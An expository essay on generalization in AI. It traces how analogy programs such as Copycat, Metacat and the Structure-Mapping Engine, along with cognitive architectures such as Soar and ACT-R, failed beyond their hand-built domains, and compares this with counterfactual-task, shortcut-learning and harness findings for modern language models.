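# What the failures of analogy-making programs and cognitive architectures teach about generalization in modern AI models

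## What counts as generalizing, and how it is tested

In artificial intelligence, a system generalizes when it does well on problems that its builders did not prepare and its training did not contain. From the 1980s on, researchers wrote programs that made analogies between simple situations, and others that aimed to model human thinking as a whole. These programs worked on the problems their builders had in mind but often failed on others. Today's large AI models learn from large amounts of text instead of following hand-written rules. They too have failed on problems unlike their training data, although the strongest models have since overcome several of the best-known failures.

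Abstraction links the two histories. An abstraction is a description of a situation that keeps the relations that matter and drops the details that do not. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) uses the word "bridge" as an example. People easily extend the word from a bridge over a river to the bridge of a song or a bridge across the gender gap, because they keep the relation (something joins two sides) and drop the steel and the water. A system with the right abstraction should generalize, but it is hard to tell from the outside whether a system has it, as a multiplication table shows.

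### A multiplication table and three questions

Suppose a teacher gives a system the multiplication table up to 12 times 12 and then asks how many chairs are in seven rows of eight. The wording is new, but 7 times 8 is in the table, so a system that has only stored the table can answer 56 by matching the question to that entry.

Next the teacher asks for 13 times 14. The table has no such entry, so the system reaches 182 only if it has something more general than the table. This question is out-of-distribution, meaning it differs from the examples the system learned from in a way that matters to the task. The chairs also differed from the examples, but they don't affect multiplication.

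Finally the teacher asks for 7 times 8 in base 9, where the digits count ones and nines instead of ones and tens. Fifty-six is six nines and two ones, so the answer is 62, and a system that replies "56" has recited the table. A question like this is a counterfactual task, which is a familiar task with one convention changed so that remembered answers no longer help.

Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance after a change that should not matter, or that people cope with easily. For example, a system is brittle if it always gets 7 times 8 right but fails when the question adds an irrelevant detail, such as that the chairs being counted are red.

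The hardest case to catch is the shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test but is not the rule the test was meant to measure. Suppose the teacher keeps 7 times 8 out of the lessons and uses it as a test. The system could average the table's entries for 7 times 7 and 7 times 9, which are 49 and 63, and get 56. Averaging gives the exact answer for any missing product with a known neighbour on each side, because each row of the table rises in equal steps. The system would score full marks on such a test but would have no way to work out 13 times 14, which has no neighbours in the table.

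*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes how neural networks can learn a shortcut instead of the intended rule. Machine-learning researchers usually split their data at random into a training part and a test part, so a shortcut that works on one also works on the other. Only test data that differ systematically from the training data can distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule. In the paper's toy demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons using images that always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify by location. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended depends on the observer, which matters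 whenever a system solves a puzzle in a way nobody expected.

### Changing the convention

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, turned the base-9 question into a testing method. They treat a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ is the "world", meaning the conventions in force. For multiplication, $f_{10}(7,8)=56$ and $f_9(7,8)=62$. The procedure is the same in both worlds, but the mapping from question to answer changes. If a system has learned the procedure, its scores in the two worlds should be close.

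They tried this on 11 tasks with four models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4. For arithmetic they used two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. To check that the models weren't simply ignoring the instruction about the base, they also asked which number comes after a given one (after 8 in base 9 comes 10). Scores dropped on the changed versions, in arithmetic sometimes from near-perfect to near-zero. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. This looks like an effect of how often each base appears in training text. Giving the models up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

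Some of the gap may have nothing to do with recitation. Wu and colleagues point out that base 11 has an extra digit to handle and that sums in base 9 are on average longer. They also suspect that people would be slower in an unfamiliar base but would succeed given enough time, which a single attempt by a model may not allow for. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports that on one set of base-7 multiplications, a model labelled R1-14B was right on the first try 14% of the time but solved 84% of the problems within 32 tries. The first-try score alone would have suggested that the model could hardly do the task, when it could solve most of the problems, though unreliably. R1-14B is far weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, and the 2023 scores are older still, so the lasting contribution of this work is its method.

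### Two older research programs

One line of work studied analogy in microworlds, which are small artificial domains, such as short strings of letters, that researchers choose so that they can study thinking in isolation. In a typical puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to say what pqrs changes to. This requires no knowledge of the world, so the difficulty should lie in seeing what is alike. The best-known example is Copycat, a program that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter built with Mitchell to solve such puzzles. Mitchell stresses that the program was meant to illustrate an account of analogy that holds in any domain, not just letter strings. But because a microworld is small, a builder can write in every concept the domain needs, and Mitchell lists Copycat's hand-made concepts among its limitations.

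The other line of work produced cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of mechanisms for memory, learning and decision-making, meant to stay the same across tasks while the knowledge put into it changes. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimates that there are around three hundred, and warns against confusing an architecture with the models people build in it. Soar and ACT-R are the most prominent. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes ACT-R as aimed mainly at modelling human behaviour and Soar at building capable general agents, with considerable overlap.

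ACT-R and Soar both use working memory and production rules. Working memory holds what a system is currently attending to: its picture of the situation, its goals and anything it has just recalled. ACT-R limits working memory to a fixed set of slots, while Soar sets no cap on the number of items. A production rule is an if-then rule that acts when its conditions match the contents of working memory. Its action changes those contents, which may trigger another rule.

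In the earlier example of 13 times 14, working memory holds the goal of finding the product. One rule might be that if a factor is larger than 12, the system splits it into ten and the remainder. After that rule has acted on both factors, working memory holds four smaller products, 10 times 10, 10 times 4, 3 times 10 and 3 times 4. Long-term memory supplies 100, 40, 30 and 12, and an adding rule gives 182. In models of human behaviour, each such step takes about 50 milliseconds, so a modeller can compare the program's timing with a person's. The splitting rule lets the system multiply numbers well beyond its table, but whether it has generalized depends on where the rule came from.

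### Language models, reasoning models and harnesses

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections whenever its output is wrong, and the network comes to represent patterns in the data that no programmer specified. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long chain of steps before it answers.

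Models do arithmetic much better when they write out the steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without written steps, but even frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones that way. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found the same divide between models with and without long reasoning, and reports that long reasoning used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens (the word-pieces a model reads and writes) for a single calculation.

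One explanation is that steps turn an unfamiliar problem into a series of familiar ones, as the splitting rule did with 13 times 14. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) consider a model trained on the single steps of a task but never on a complete solution. They prove that its expected error on the whole task is at most the sum of its expected errors on the steps, times a factor that depends on how much text each step takes but not on the number of steps. The sum can still grow as the chain gets longer. The guarantee covers new combinations of known steps, but not problems that need a step the model has never learned. Their experiments also suggest that the model has to keep explicit track of where it is in the task.

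Many current systems also run the model inside a harness, which is software that controls what the model sees, what it remembers between steps and what tools it can use. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and gives the coding tools Claude Code and Codex as examples. If a harness includes a calculator, the combined system will answer 13 times 14 correctly whatever the model has learned about multiplication.

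Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, measured how much the harness around a model can change its score. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, GPT-5.4 mini solved 36% inside a harness written as code, and 57% when the Codex agent received a plain-language version of the same harness as its instructions. An automated process had tuned the code version with a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, so some of the gap may come from a poor fit between that harness and GPT-5.4 mini. On a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, with another harness, the versions scored within two points of one another. An agent's score therefore measures the model and harness together, and on some tasks the choice of harness matters a great deal.

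### Three ways to fail

A system can fail by giving a wrong answer to a changed problem, which is the failure Wu and colleagues looked for. This failure is the easiest to see but not always easy to interpret, because the change may have made the problem harder or the system may have misread the instruction.

A system can also give the right answer by an unintended rule. Mitchell describes an example involving RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated problems in the style of an intelligence test, in which the solver picks the figure that completes a grid. College students scored about 84%. A research team then trained a network on only the eight candidate answers, without the grid, and it scored about 90%. The makers of the test had produced each wrong answer by altering one feature of the right one, so the right answer was the candidate with the most common shape, shading and size. Geirhos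 and colleagues describe a similar problem with a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token in the image, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. It did badly on scans from new hospitals.

A system can also fail because its builders never wrote the rule it needed, even if it applied every existing rule correctly. TacAir-Soar, a program built in the Soar architecture, flew simulated fighter aircraft in a large military exercise using more than 8,000 production rules that its developers drew from experts and standard doctrine. Taatgen and Anderson, in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cognitive Architectures*, call it a great success at behaving like a pilot, but ask how much of that success came from the architecture and how much from clever modellers and good experts. Soar can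 learn new rules, but the developers did not use that ability in this project.

### Who did the abstracting

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) draws the distinction needed for Taatgen and Anderson's question, between two meanings of generalization. System-centric generalization is a system's ability to handle situations it has not met. Developer-aware generalization, the stricter notion, is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met, so whatever the developer knew and built in counts as part of the system's past experience.

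A pocket calculator illustrates the difference. It can multiply 13 by 14 correctly even if it has never done so before, but the engineer who designed it already knew how to multiply any two numbers, so the problem is new only to the calculator. Chollet denies that such a device generalizes at all. He says the same of a sorting algorithm that someone has proved correct, since no uncertainty remains. His historical example is ANALOGY, a program that Thomas Evans wrote in the 1960s to solve geometric analogies from intelligence tests. In Chollet's view, Evans solved the abstract form of the problems himself and then wrote the solution as a program.

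Chollet argues that developers can reach any level of skill at a task by using unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited examples, which hides how little the system generalizes. This makes generalization hard to test in language models, because their developers have not read most of the training text and could not list what is in it. Wu and colleagues admit that they cannot know how rare base-9 arithmetic was in the text their models learned from, so a good score on a changed task may overstate what a model can do with a convention that is new to it.

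Every case requires asking whether the system or its maker did the abstracting. For an analogy program, this means examining the list of concepts and the form in which the builder described each problem. For a language model, it means examining the training data. For an agent, it also means examining the harness, since a developer who has seen the test can build the hard part of the solution into the harness unnoticed.

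### Programs and theories

Most of the older programs were meant as theories of human thinking, and this changes what their failures mean. Thagard (1982), in *Programs, Theories, and Models*, argued that a program is not a theory. When it runs, it simulates a system of the kind that a model describes, and the model only approximates the theory. Every program also contains details that nobody attributes to people. If a simulation of how children multiply crashed on 13 times 14 because the programmer had reserved space for only 12 rows, the crash would not be evidence about children.

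The same slack can protect a bad theory, as critics of cognitive architectures have argued. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) objects that Allen Newell, one of Soar's creators, did not deal with "irrelevant specification" in his case for it. This is the problem that anyone writing a working program must settle many matters that the theory leaves open. Taatgen and Anderson report the complaint that architectures have so many adjustable parts that they can fit any result. Newell replied, drawing on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, that scientists should judge an architecture as a theory that develops over time. In *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures*, Cooper (2007) thinks that Newell followed this principle only loosely with Soar, but that it is sound and that an architecture can make scientific progress even if no single experiment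 could refute it. For Taatgen and Anderson, the better models need less task-specific knowledge and can predict the results of experiments nobody has run yet. By that standard, a failure counts against the theory when it comes from the fixed machinery, or when the modeller can repair it only by adding another rule for each new problem.

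## Copycat and Metacat: letter-string analogies with built-in concepts

The Copycat project began in 1983. Its builders meant the program to model how people decide that two situations are alike. Hofstadter and Mitchell, in *The Copycat Project*, a chapter of a 1995 book, start with an easy case. If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? Almost everyone answers ijl, describing the change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" (the next letter of the alphabet) and applying that rule to ijk.

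Their next puzzle is harder. If aabc becomes aabd, what does ijkk become? The same rule, applied literally, gives ijkl, which changes only one of the two k's. Many people change both and answer ijll. A few also take the doubled a into account and pair aa with kk, at opposite ends of the strings, which leaves c to pair with i. Because this pairing runs backwards, they replace i with the letter before it and get hjkk.

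To reach these answers, a person has to replace some concepts with related ones. To get ijll, they replace "letter" with "group of letters". To get hjkk, they replace "rightmost" with "leftmost" and "successor" with "predecessor". Hofstadter and Mitchell call each such replacement a slippage. The hard part is making slippages only where they suit the puzzle, since the same reversals in the ijk puzzle would give hjk, which makes no sense as an answer.

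### The parts of the program

Copycat's permanent knowledge is the Slipnet, a network of about 60 concepts. They include the 26 letters, a few small numbers, and ideas such as successor, leftmost, group, sameness and opposite. Links join related concepts, and the shorter the link, the more easily one concept can slip into the other.

The link lengths change during a run. The links between left and right, between successor and predecessor, and between the first and last positions in the alphabet are all labeled "opposite", which is itself a concept in the network. When "opposite" becomes active, every link with that label shrinks, so one reversal makes other reversals more likely.

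Each concept also has a fixed conceptual depth, a number for how far it is from what is directly visible in the string. Opposite is deeper than successor, which is deeper than the letter a. Deep concepts lose activation slowly, so they keep influencing the run once they become relevant. They also slip less easily, so the program tends to keep deep similarities and give up shallow ones.

The Workspace holds the puzzle. At first it contains only the letters, with labels for those at the ends of the strings. The program then adds bonds between neighbouring letters, groups of bonded letters, bridges between matching parts of different strings, and a rule for how the first string changed.

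Small pieces of code called codelets do all the building, and no central procedure directs them. They wait in a pool called the Coderack, and the program picks the next one to run at random, with more urgent codelets more likely to be picked. One codelet might propose a bond between the two r's in mrrjjj, another might estimate how well that bond fits with the rest, and a third might build it. An active concept in the Slipnet adds codelets that search for more instances of it, so finding one group of identical letters raises the chance of finding another.

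The builders call the effect a parallel terraced scan. Many possible readings of the strings get a quick first check, and only those that do well get a longer, more demanding one. Mitchell and Hofstadter, in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* (1989), compare this to a gambler playing a slot machine with two arms and unknown payoffs. The gambler's best strategy is to keep trying both arms but increasingly favour the one that looks better as evidence comes in.

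Temperature, a number from 0 to 100, sets how strongly the program favours urgent codelets. It falls as the program builds more and better structure, and rises when structures break. At high temperatures the program chooses codelets almost at random, and at low temperatures it almost always runs the most urgent one next. Simulated annealing, a search method that also uses a temperature, lowers it on a schedule fixed in advance, whereas Copycat's temperature depends on the state of the Workspace. The final temperature also serves as the program's rating of its answer, with lower meaning better.

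Because of the randomness, Copycat gives different answers on different runs. The developers' group fargonauts publishes a Python version and gives an example of ten runs on "abc becomes abd, ppqqrr becomes ?". The program answered ppqqss six times, at an average final temperature of 23.4, and ppqqrs four times, at 37.3.

### From letters to lengths

Suppose that abc becomes abd and the solver has to change mrrjjj in the same way. In his dissertation *Metacat*, written under Hofstadter, Marshall (1999) reports that most people answer mrrkkk or mrrjjk. Copycat produces both answers in nearly the same way. Codelets build the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" and a bridge from the c in abc to something at the right end of mrrjjj. If the bridge leads to the last j alone, the program applies the rule unchanged and gets mrrjjk. If codelets have already grouped the three j's,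 the bridge can lead to the whole group. "Letter" then slips to "group", and the program changes all three j's to get mrrkkk.

Neither answer reflects the lengths of the groups in mrrjjj. These are one, two and three, so they go up by one at each step, just as the letters of abc do. The matching change is to add a fourth j, which gives mrrjjjj. Reading the string by letters alone cannot produce this answer, because m, r and j do not follow one another in the alphabet.

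Marshall describes how Copycat can reach the answer mrrjjjj. Codelets first build the groups rr and jjj, which activates the concept of a sameness group. A codelet is then likely to treat the single m as a group of length one, which would be pointless in most puzzles. This activates the concept of length, and codelets can bond the three groups as one, two, three. The whole string then forms a successor group that matches abc as a whole, provided that "which letter" slips to "how long". The program translates its rule into "replace the length of the rightmost group by its successor" and adds a fourth j.

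Mitchell ran the program 1,000 times on this puzzle, and mrrkkk was by far the most common answer. Marshall considers it a strength of the model that the subtler answers appear only occasionally. People may never think of mrrjjjj themselves, though they easily understand it when somebody suggests it.

### The dead end at z

If abc becomes abd, what does xyz become? The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with its successor, but z has none. Many people answer xya, treating the alphabet as circular. Copycat's builders deliberately ruled this out so that the solver would have to find another way to read the problem.

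In one run that Mitchell and Hofstadter describe, the temperature starts at 100 and drops to 76 and then 71 as codelets match a with x, b with y and c with z. The temperature is almost zero when the program tries to apply the rule and hits what its builders call a snag. It then jumps back to 100, so existing structures break more easily. The program also activates the concept of z, which caused the snag. Activation spreads from z to "last in the alphabet" and from there to "first in the alphabet", which describes a. A codelet then builds a bridge between a and z, with two slippages, leftmost to rightmost and first to last.

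With this bridge in place, the program starts to read xyz from right to left, and the temperature falls to 60. The c in abc now pairs with x, and "successor" slips to "predecessor". The translated rule is "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", which gives wyz.

The main outcomes depend on how the program matches the strings and how it describes the change from c to d:

| | Rule: the rightmost letter becomes its successor | Rule: the rightmost letter becomes d |
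|---|---|---|
| Strings run the same way, so c matches z | Snag: z has no successor | xyd |
| Strings run opposite ways, so c matches x | wyz | dyz |

A fifth possibility, yyz, results when the program swaps the ends of the string but leaves "successor" unchanged, so that x becomes y.

The 1989 version rarely produced wyz. It more often answered xyd, yyz or even xyz, which results from the rule "replace all c's by d's" because the string has no c to replace. On most runs it never built the bridge from a to z, or built it and soon destroyed it. Yet Marshall cites later results from Mitchell in which wyz had an average final temperature of 14, against 44 for yyz. The program's ratings thus agreed with many people's judgment that wyz is the better answer.

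### What the builders fixed by hand

The builders chose the program's concepts, the depth of each and the normal distances between them. They gave "opposite" a high depth because they had noticed that such concepts turn up in many situations and often underlie the best insights. They also made the program bond identical letters more quickly than successive ones and tend not to use numbers, especially numbers as large as five. The letters have no shapes, sounds or meanings, and the only relations between them are sameness, successor and predecessor.

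None of this changes with experience. The Slipnet adjusts during a run and then returns to its starting state, and it never gains a new concept. Chollet asks whether the system or its developer did the abstracting, and here each did part of it. The program has to select and combine the concepts a puzzle needs, with no hand-written rule for answering wyz. But it can read mrrjjj as one, two, three only because its developers gave it numbers and linked them with the same successor relation as the letters.

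Hofstadter and Mitchell (1988), in *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making*, reported that Copycat could turn ssrrqqpp into ssrrqqoo, but that harder strings, including mrrjjj, xyz and ace, would need additions to the architecture. Later versions handled mrrjjj and xyz. The string ace goes up two letters at a time, so a solver who sees this can change it to acg. Eleven years later, Marshall still listed this "double successorship" among possible extensions to his own improved program. Copycat can chain successors into long groups, but it cannot form "the successor of the successor" as a new relation. The failure therefore comes from the fixed architecture. If a builder simply added double successorship to the Slipnet, triple successorship would have to be added next.

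### What Copycat could not do

In his second chapter, Marshall describes three weaknesses of Copycat. The program has no insight into its own behaviour. It can rate an answer by temperature, but a single number cannot explain why an answer is good or what idea it rests on. It also occasionally produces bizarre answers, for example by grouping the last three letters of ppqqrrss as rss. Marshall accepts these answers because a program must be able to take odd paths to find creative ones, but he objects that Copycat cannot detect when an answer rests on an arbitrary choice.

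Copycat also has no memory of what it has tried. After the snag at z, it usually rebuilds the structures it has just broken and hits the same snag again. On the xyz puzzle it hits the snag an average of nine times per run, and sometimes 20 or 30 times. People may repeat a failed idea once or twice before they get bored or try something else. Copycat erases the Workspace between runs, so it cannot compare two answers to the same puzzle.

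The third weakness is that Copycat can describe the change from abc to its altered form only if exactly one letter has changed. If abc becomes cba or abcc, the program cannot form any rule, though a person sees at once that the first is abc reversed and the second is abc with its last letter doubled. Copycat's builders had concentrated on how strings are alike, so the program can build elaborate matches between abc and mrrjjj, but they had left the differences between strings for later.

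### What Metacat added

Metacat, Marshall's extension of Copycat, keeps the Slipnet, the Workspace and the codelets. It adds a record of the program's own activity that codelets can search for patterns, much as they search the letters. Marshall calls this self-watching.

The record contains only the larger events of a run, such as a snag, a new answer or the activation of an important concept. With each event the program stores themes, which are short descriptions of how it currently interprets the problem. The theme "String position: identity" means that letters in the same position match each other, and "String position: opposite" means that the first letter of one string matches the last letter of the other. A theme's activation can range from −100 to +100. A strongly positive theme pushes codelets to build structures that fit it, and a strongly negative one pushes them to avoid such structures.

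A run on the xyz puzzle shows how the mechanism works. Each step is the action of one codelet. The program hits the usual snag three times, the last two at steps 904 and 1,031. At step 1,197 a codelet detects that the three snags have the same themes and sets "string position: identity" to a strongly negative value. The program soon replaces the bridges from a to x and from c to z with bridges from a to z and from c to x. This pressure ends at step 1,718 and the new reading starts to break down, but a second codelet applies the same pressure at step 2,001. This time the program connects "first" with "last", and at step 2,170 it answers wyz. Marshall chose this run to illustrate the program's strengths, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

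Metacat's self-watching helps less when the fault is in the rule, because the themes it suppresses describe how the two strings match. In another puzzle, eqe becomes qeq, and the program has to change abbbc in the same way. It builds the rule "swap the letters of all objects in the string", which makes no sense for three different letters. It also builds a plainer rule that would give qeeeq, but it strongly favours the more abstract one. From step 1,104 it keeps running into the same problem, and at step 5,933 it stops without an answer. Stopping is some progress, since Copycat would have had no way to detect that it was stuck.

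Metacat also stores its answers in an episodic memory. According to Marshall's *Metacat Home Page*, if the user lets a run continue after an answer, the program looks for others and does not repeat one with the same letters and the same rule. The stored themes let it compare answers across puzzles. For example, when rst becomes rsu, xyz can again become wyz if the strings are read in opposite directions. But there is less reason to reverse direction here, because r is not the first letter of the alphabet. Metacat can identify this as the difference between the two wyz answers, which Copycat could not do.

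A user can also give Metacat an answer and have it work backwards to a reading that supports it. In one case it compared the rule for changing abc to abd with a rule for changing xyz to wyz, found that they differed by two reversals, and rebuilt its match between the strings to fit. The richer rules that make this possible can describe swaps, reversals and changes of length, so Metacat can attempt puzzles that begin with abc becoming cba.

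### New faults

The richer rules brought a new problem, which Marshall describes in his fifth chapter. When eeqee becomes qeeq, a natural description is that the groups swap letters and lengths, so each ee becomes q and the q becomes ee. Metacat can find this rule, but it also builds many others. One has six separate instructions: change the leftmost group to q, shorten it by one, change the middle group to e, lengthen it by one, change the rightmost group to q, and shorten it by one.

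All of these rules correctly turn eeqee into qeeq, so telling them apart requires another string. Applied to xxixx, the swap gives ixxi, while the six instructions give qeeq again because they name the letters q and e. The swap keeps the relation between the groups, whereas the longer rule stores the details of one example. Metacat does rate most of the clumsy rules as poor, but Marshall objects that a person would not think of them in the first place, and that someone who regularly saw the world this way would be cause for concern.

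The themes can also misrepresent an answer. In the puzzle where aabc becomes aabd, Metacat judged the answers ijll and hjkk essentially the same, though hjkk depends on reading one string backwards. This happened because the program found the reversed match shortly before the run ended, when the theme for the old match was still stronger. In the xyz puzzle, Metacat once rated yyz above wyz because it happened to record the symmetry of a and z only on the run that produced yyz. Even Copycat's temperatures correctly favored wyz.

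Working backwards could fail on easy cases as well. Given dyz as an answer to the xyz puzzle, the program stopped in one run after more than 3,000 steps without building the rule "change the rightmost letter to d". Marshall points out that people notice at once that abd and dyz both contain a d. Metacat could not compare those two strings directly. He also admits that its memory would not scale, because the program compares each new answer with every stored answer.

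### Other domains, other small worlds

Copycat was one of several programs from Hofstadter's group. Before it, Jumbo rearranged letters into plausible English words, and Seek-Whence continued number sequences. A later program, Tabletop, worked with cups, glasses and cutlery on a table. Someone touches an object on one side, and the program has to "do the same thing" from the other side. If the person touches a fork, for example, the program might touch a spoon if no fork is within reach. Letter Spirit had the more ambitious goal of taking a few letters drawn in one style on a small grid and designing the rest of the alphabet to match. By 1999 it could classify letters and judge their style, and work on the design stage was under way. Another program, from the late 2000s, applied codelets to melodies, most of them at first only four bars long.

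These programs don't use letter strings, but each works in another small domain that its builders described in advance. Tabletop shares Copycat's main design, including a network of context-sensitive concepts and a temperature, but its builders had to write a new set of concepts and calculate temperature somewhat differently. So the mechanism does not depend on letters, but moving it to a new domain required a person who already knew which concepts that domain needed.

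### Is a small world a fair test?

Marshall defends isolating a microworld by comparing it to the frictionless surfaces of physics, which let physicists find the laws of motion before dealing with complications. To argue that the program's lessons apply beyond letters, Hofstadter and Mitchell treat successor as an idealized version of relations such as "parent of" or "employed by", and a group like abc as an idealized family or workplace.

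Marshall quotes an objection from Kenneth Forbus and colleagues, who work on a rival program, the Structure-Mapping Engine. They argue that the most important use of analogy is to carry ideas from one field to another, which a model confined to a single domain cannot show. Marshall replies that the answer mrrjjjj is a small example of this, since abc is organized by letters and mrrjjj by group lengths. The reply is only partly right, because although the program does move from one set of concepts to another, its builders had already put both sets in one network and labelled the steps in both "successor", whereas someone who first compares an atom with the solar system has to discover the relation they share.

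The comparison with friction also depends on what the builders left out. Marshall names two omissions, finding relevant knowledge in a large memory and learning new concepts, and says they can wait until researchers understand concepts better. But Copycat is partly a theory of how a few relevant concepts come to mind while the rest stay dormant. It has only about 60 concepts, nearly all chosen because they matter to letter puzzles, so this task is far easier for Copycat than for a person, and the terraced scan has much less to do. The results show that the scan can work at this size, but not whether it would work with thousands of concepts.

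A program that works only in its own domain is also hard to compare with its rivals. Burns and Holyoak (1994) note that Copycat and ACME, a competing model of analogy, were difficult to evaluate against each other because their designers built them for different problems. Since Copycat solved only letter-string problems, good results from either program on its own problems could not show that its approach was better.

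Copycat's design should make it very robust to a reordered alphabet. The program treats letters as arbitrary tokens joined by successor links, so a programmer could reorder them by moving the links, and the rest of the program would run as before. But Copycat cannot learn a new order from the puzzle, which people can do and which researchers have since asked language models to do.

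## The Structure-Mapping Engine and the dispute over hand-built descriptions

The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) compares two finished descriptions, usually written by a person, instead of building its own as Copycat does. This lets SME work on stories and physics as well as small puzzles, but it also started a long dispute about whether the program or the person was making the analogy.

### Relations over attributes

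SME implements a theory by the psychologist Dedre Gentner. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, begins by observing that two things don't need to be very alike overall to make a good analogy. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something. The analogy would be no better if they had the same shape and size.

Structure-mapping theory separates attributes, which describe one object, from relations, which connect two or more. YELLOW(sun) is an attribute and REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) is a relation. An analogy carries relations from a familiar domain, called the base, to a less familiar one, called the target, and drops the attributes. When a teacher compares a hydrogen atom to the solar system, students don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow.

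Some relations drop out too. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass belongs in the analogy. Gentner explains this with the systematicity principle: a relation is more likely to carry over if it is part of a connected system of relations that can carry over together. Mass belongs to such a system because it appears in the equations for the planet's motion:

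$$F = \frac{G\,m_p m_s}{R^2} = m_p a_p = m_s a_s$$

Here $F$ is the force between planet and sun, $R$ is the distance between them, $G$ is the gravitational constant, and $m$ and $a$ are each body's mass and acceleration. The same force acts on both bodies, so the lighter one accelerates more, which is why the planet goes around the sun. Similar equations hold for an electron and a nucleus, with electrical force in place of gravity, and neither set of equations includes temperature.

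Neither people nor programs need to know the equations to apply the principle, because Gentner's rules depend only on the form of a description, meaning how many objects a statement connects and whether it contains other statements. A statement that connects other statements, such as CAUSE, is higher-order, and the rules favour relations contained in higher-order statements. Gentner wanted the rules to work without judging content, since otherwise an analogy could not convey something new or surprising. As a result, the analogy a program finds depends heavily on how someone has written the description.

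### The solar system and the atom, step by step

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, ran the program on a simplified version of this analogy. The solar system had three statements:

```
CAUSE( GRAVITY(MASS(sun), MASS(planet)),
       ATTRACTS(sun, planet) )
CAUSE( AND( GREATER(MASS(sun), MASS(planet)),
            ATTRACTS(sun, planet) ),
       REVOLVE(planet, sun) )
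GREATER( TEMPERATURE(sun), TEMPERATURE(planet) )
```

The atom also had three:

```
CAUSE( OPPOSITE-SIGN(CHARGE(nucleus), CHARGE(electron)),
       ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron) )
GREATER( MASS(nucleus), MASS(electron) )
REVOLVE(electron, nucleus)
```

The second statement in the solar system's description explains why the planet revolves. The atom's description includes the fact that the electron revolves, but not the reason.

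SME first looks for local matches, which it treats as hypotheses. Two relations can match only if they have the same name, so ATTRACTS pairs with ATTRACTS and REVOLVE with REVOLVE. Functions, which turn an object into a quantity, can match under different names if that lets a larger statement match. MASS can pair with TEMPERATURE, so the atom's one GREATER statement pairs with both of the solar system's. Objects pair only through their roles. The sun pairs with the nucleus because each comes first in its ATTRACTS statement.

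Next, SME checks consistency. Each item may have only one partner, and two statements can match only if everything inside them also matches. The second rule eliminates the matches between CAUSE statements. For example, the solar system's first CAUSE contains GRAVITY where the atom's contains OPPOSITE-SIGN. The first rule prevents a single mapping from pairing the atom's mass comparison with both the sun's mass and its temperature.

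The program then merges the surviving matches into the largest consistent sets, called global mappings. It starts with matches that belong to the same structure in the base. The mass comparison, the attraction and the revolving are all under the solar system's second CAUSE, and all three pair the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, so SME joins them. The temperature comparison is not under any other relation and ends up in a separate mapping.

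SME can now draw candidate inferences. It copies base statements that are connected to the mapping but missing from the target, replacing each base item with its partner. It copies the second CAUSE and infers that the nucleus's greater mass, together with the attraction, causes the electron to revolve. By the same rule, the gravity statement should carry over, which would wrongly attribute the atom's attraction to gravity. SME has no knowledge of physics, so it can't reject this inference. Falkenhainer and colleagues treat each inference as a guess that another program must test.

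Finally, SME scores each mapping by adding up the evidence for its matches. Every match passes 80% of its evidence down to the matches inside it, so pairs that sit under a lot of matching structure score highest. In another example, comparing water flow with heat flow, the match between two GREATER statements has a score of 0.65 and passes down 0.52. The match below it, between a beaker's pressure and a cup of coffee's temperature, has its own score of 0.4, and combining the two gives 1 − (0.48 × 0.6) = 0.712.

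For the analogy between the solar system and the atom, the standard interpretation scored 6.03. A mapping that paired the sun's temperature with the nucleus's mass scored 4.04, and a third, which paired the sun's mass with the electron's, scored 1.87.

### A test with stories

SME's developers also compared the program with people. In one of five story sets, a hawk named Karla gives feathers to a hunter who has shot at her, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. One companion story has the same plot, but the characters are two countries, and a sale of computers replaces the gift of feathers. The other has similar characters but a different plot, in which a sportsman kills an eagle with a bolt that carries her own feathers. People judged the story with the same plot to be the sounder match, but surface resemblance helped them more when they tried to recall the original story.

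With its analogy rules, SME scored the countries story 22.4 and the eagle story 16.8. With rules that count only surface features, it scored them 6.4 and 7.7. Its rankings agreed well with people's over the five sets. The surface-feature result is weaker evidence about memory than it might seem, because SME measured only surface overlap and did not have to find the hawk story among many others. Gentner (2025) notes in *Analogy* that other researchers later disputed the claim that people retrieve memories mainly by surface features.

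People translated every story into predicates before SME processed it. Falkenhainer and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the translator a lot of freedom, which they tried to limit by using one standard vocabulary for all their experiments.

### The critique

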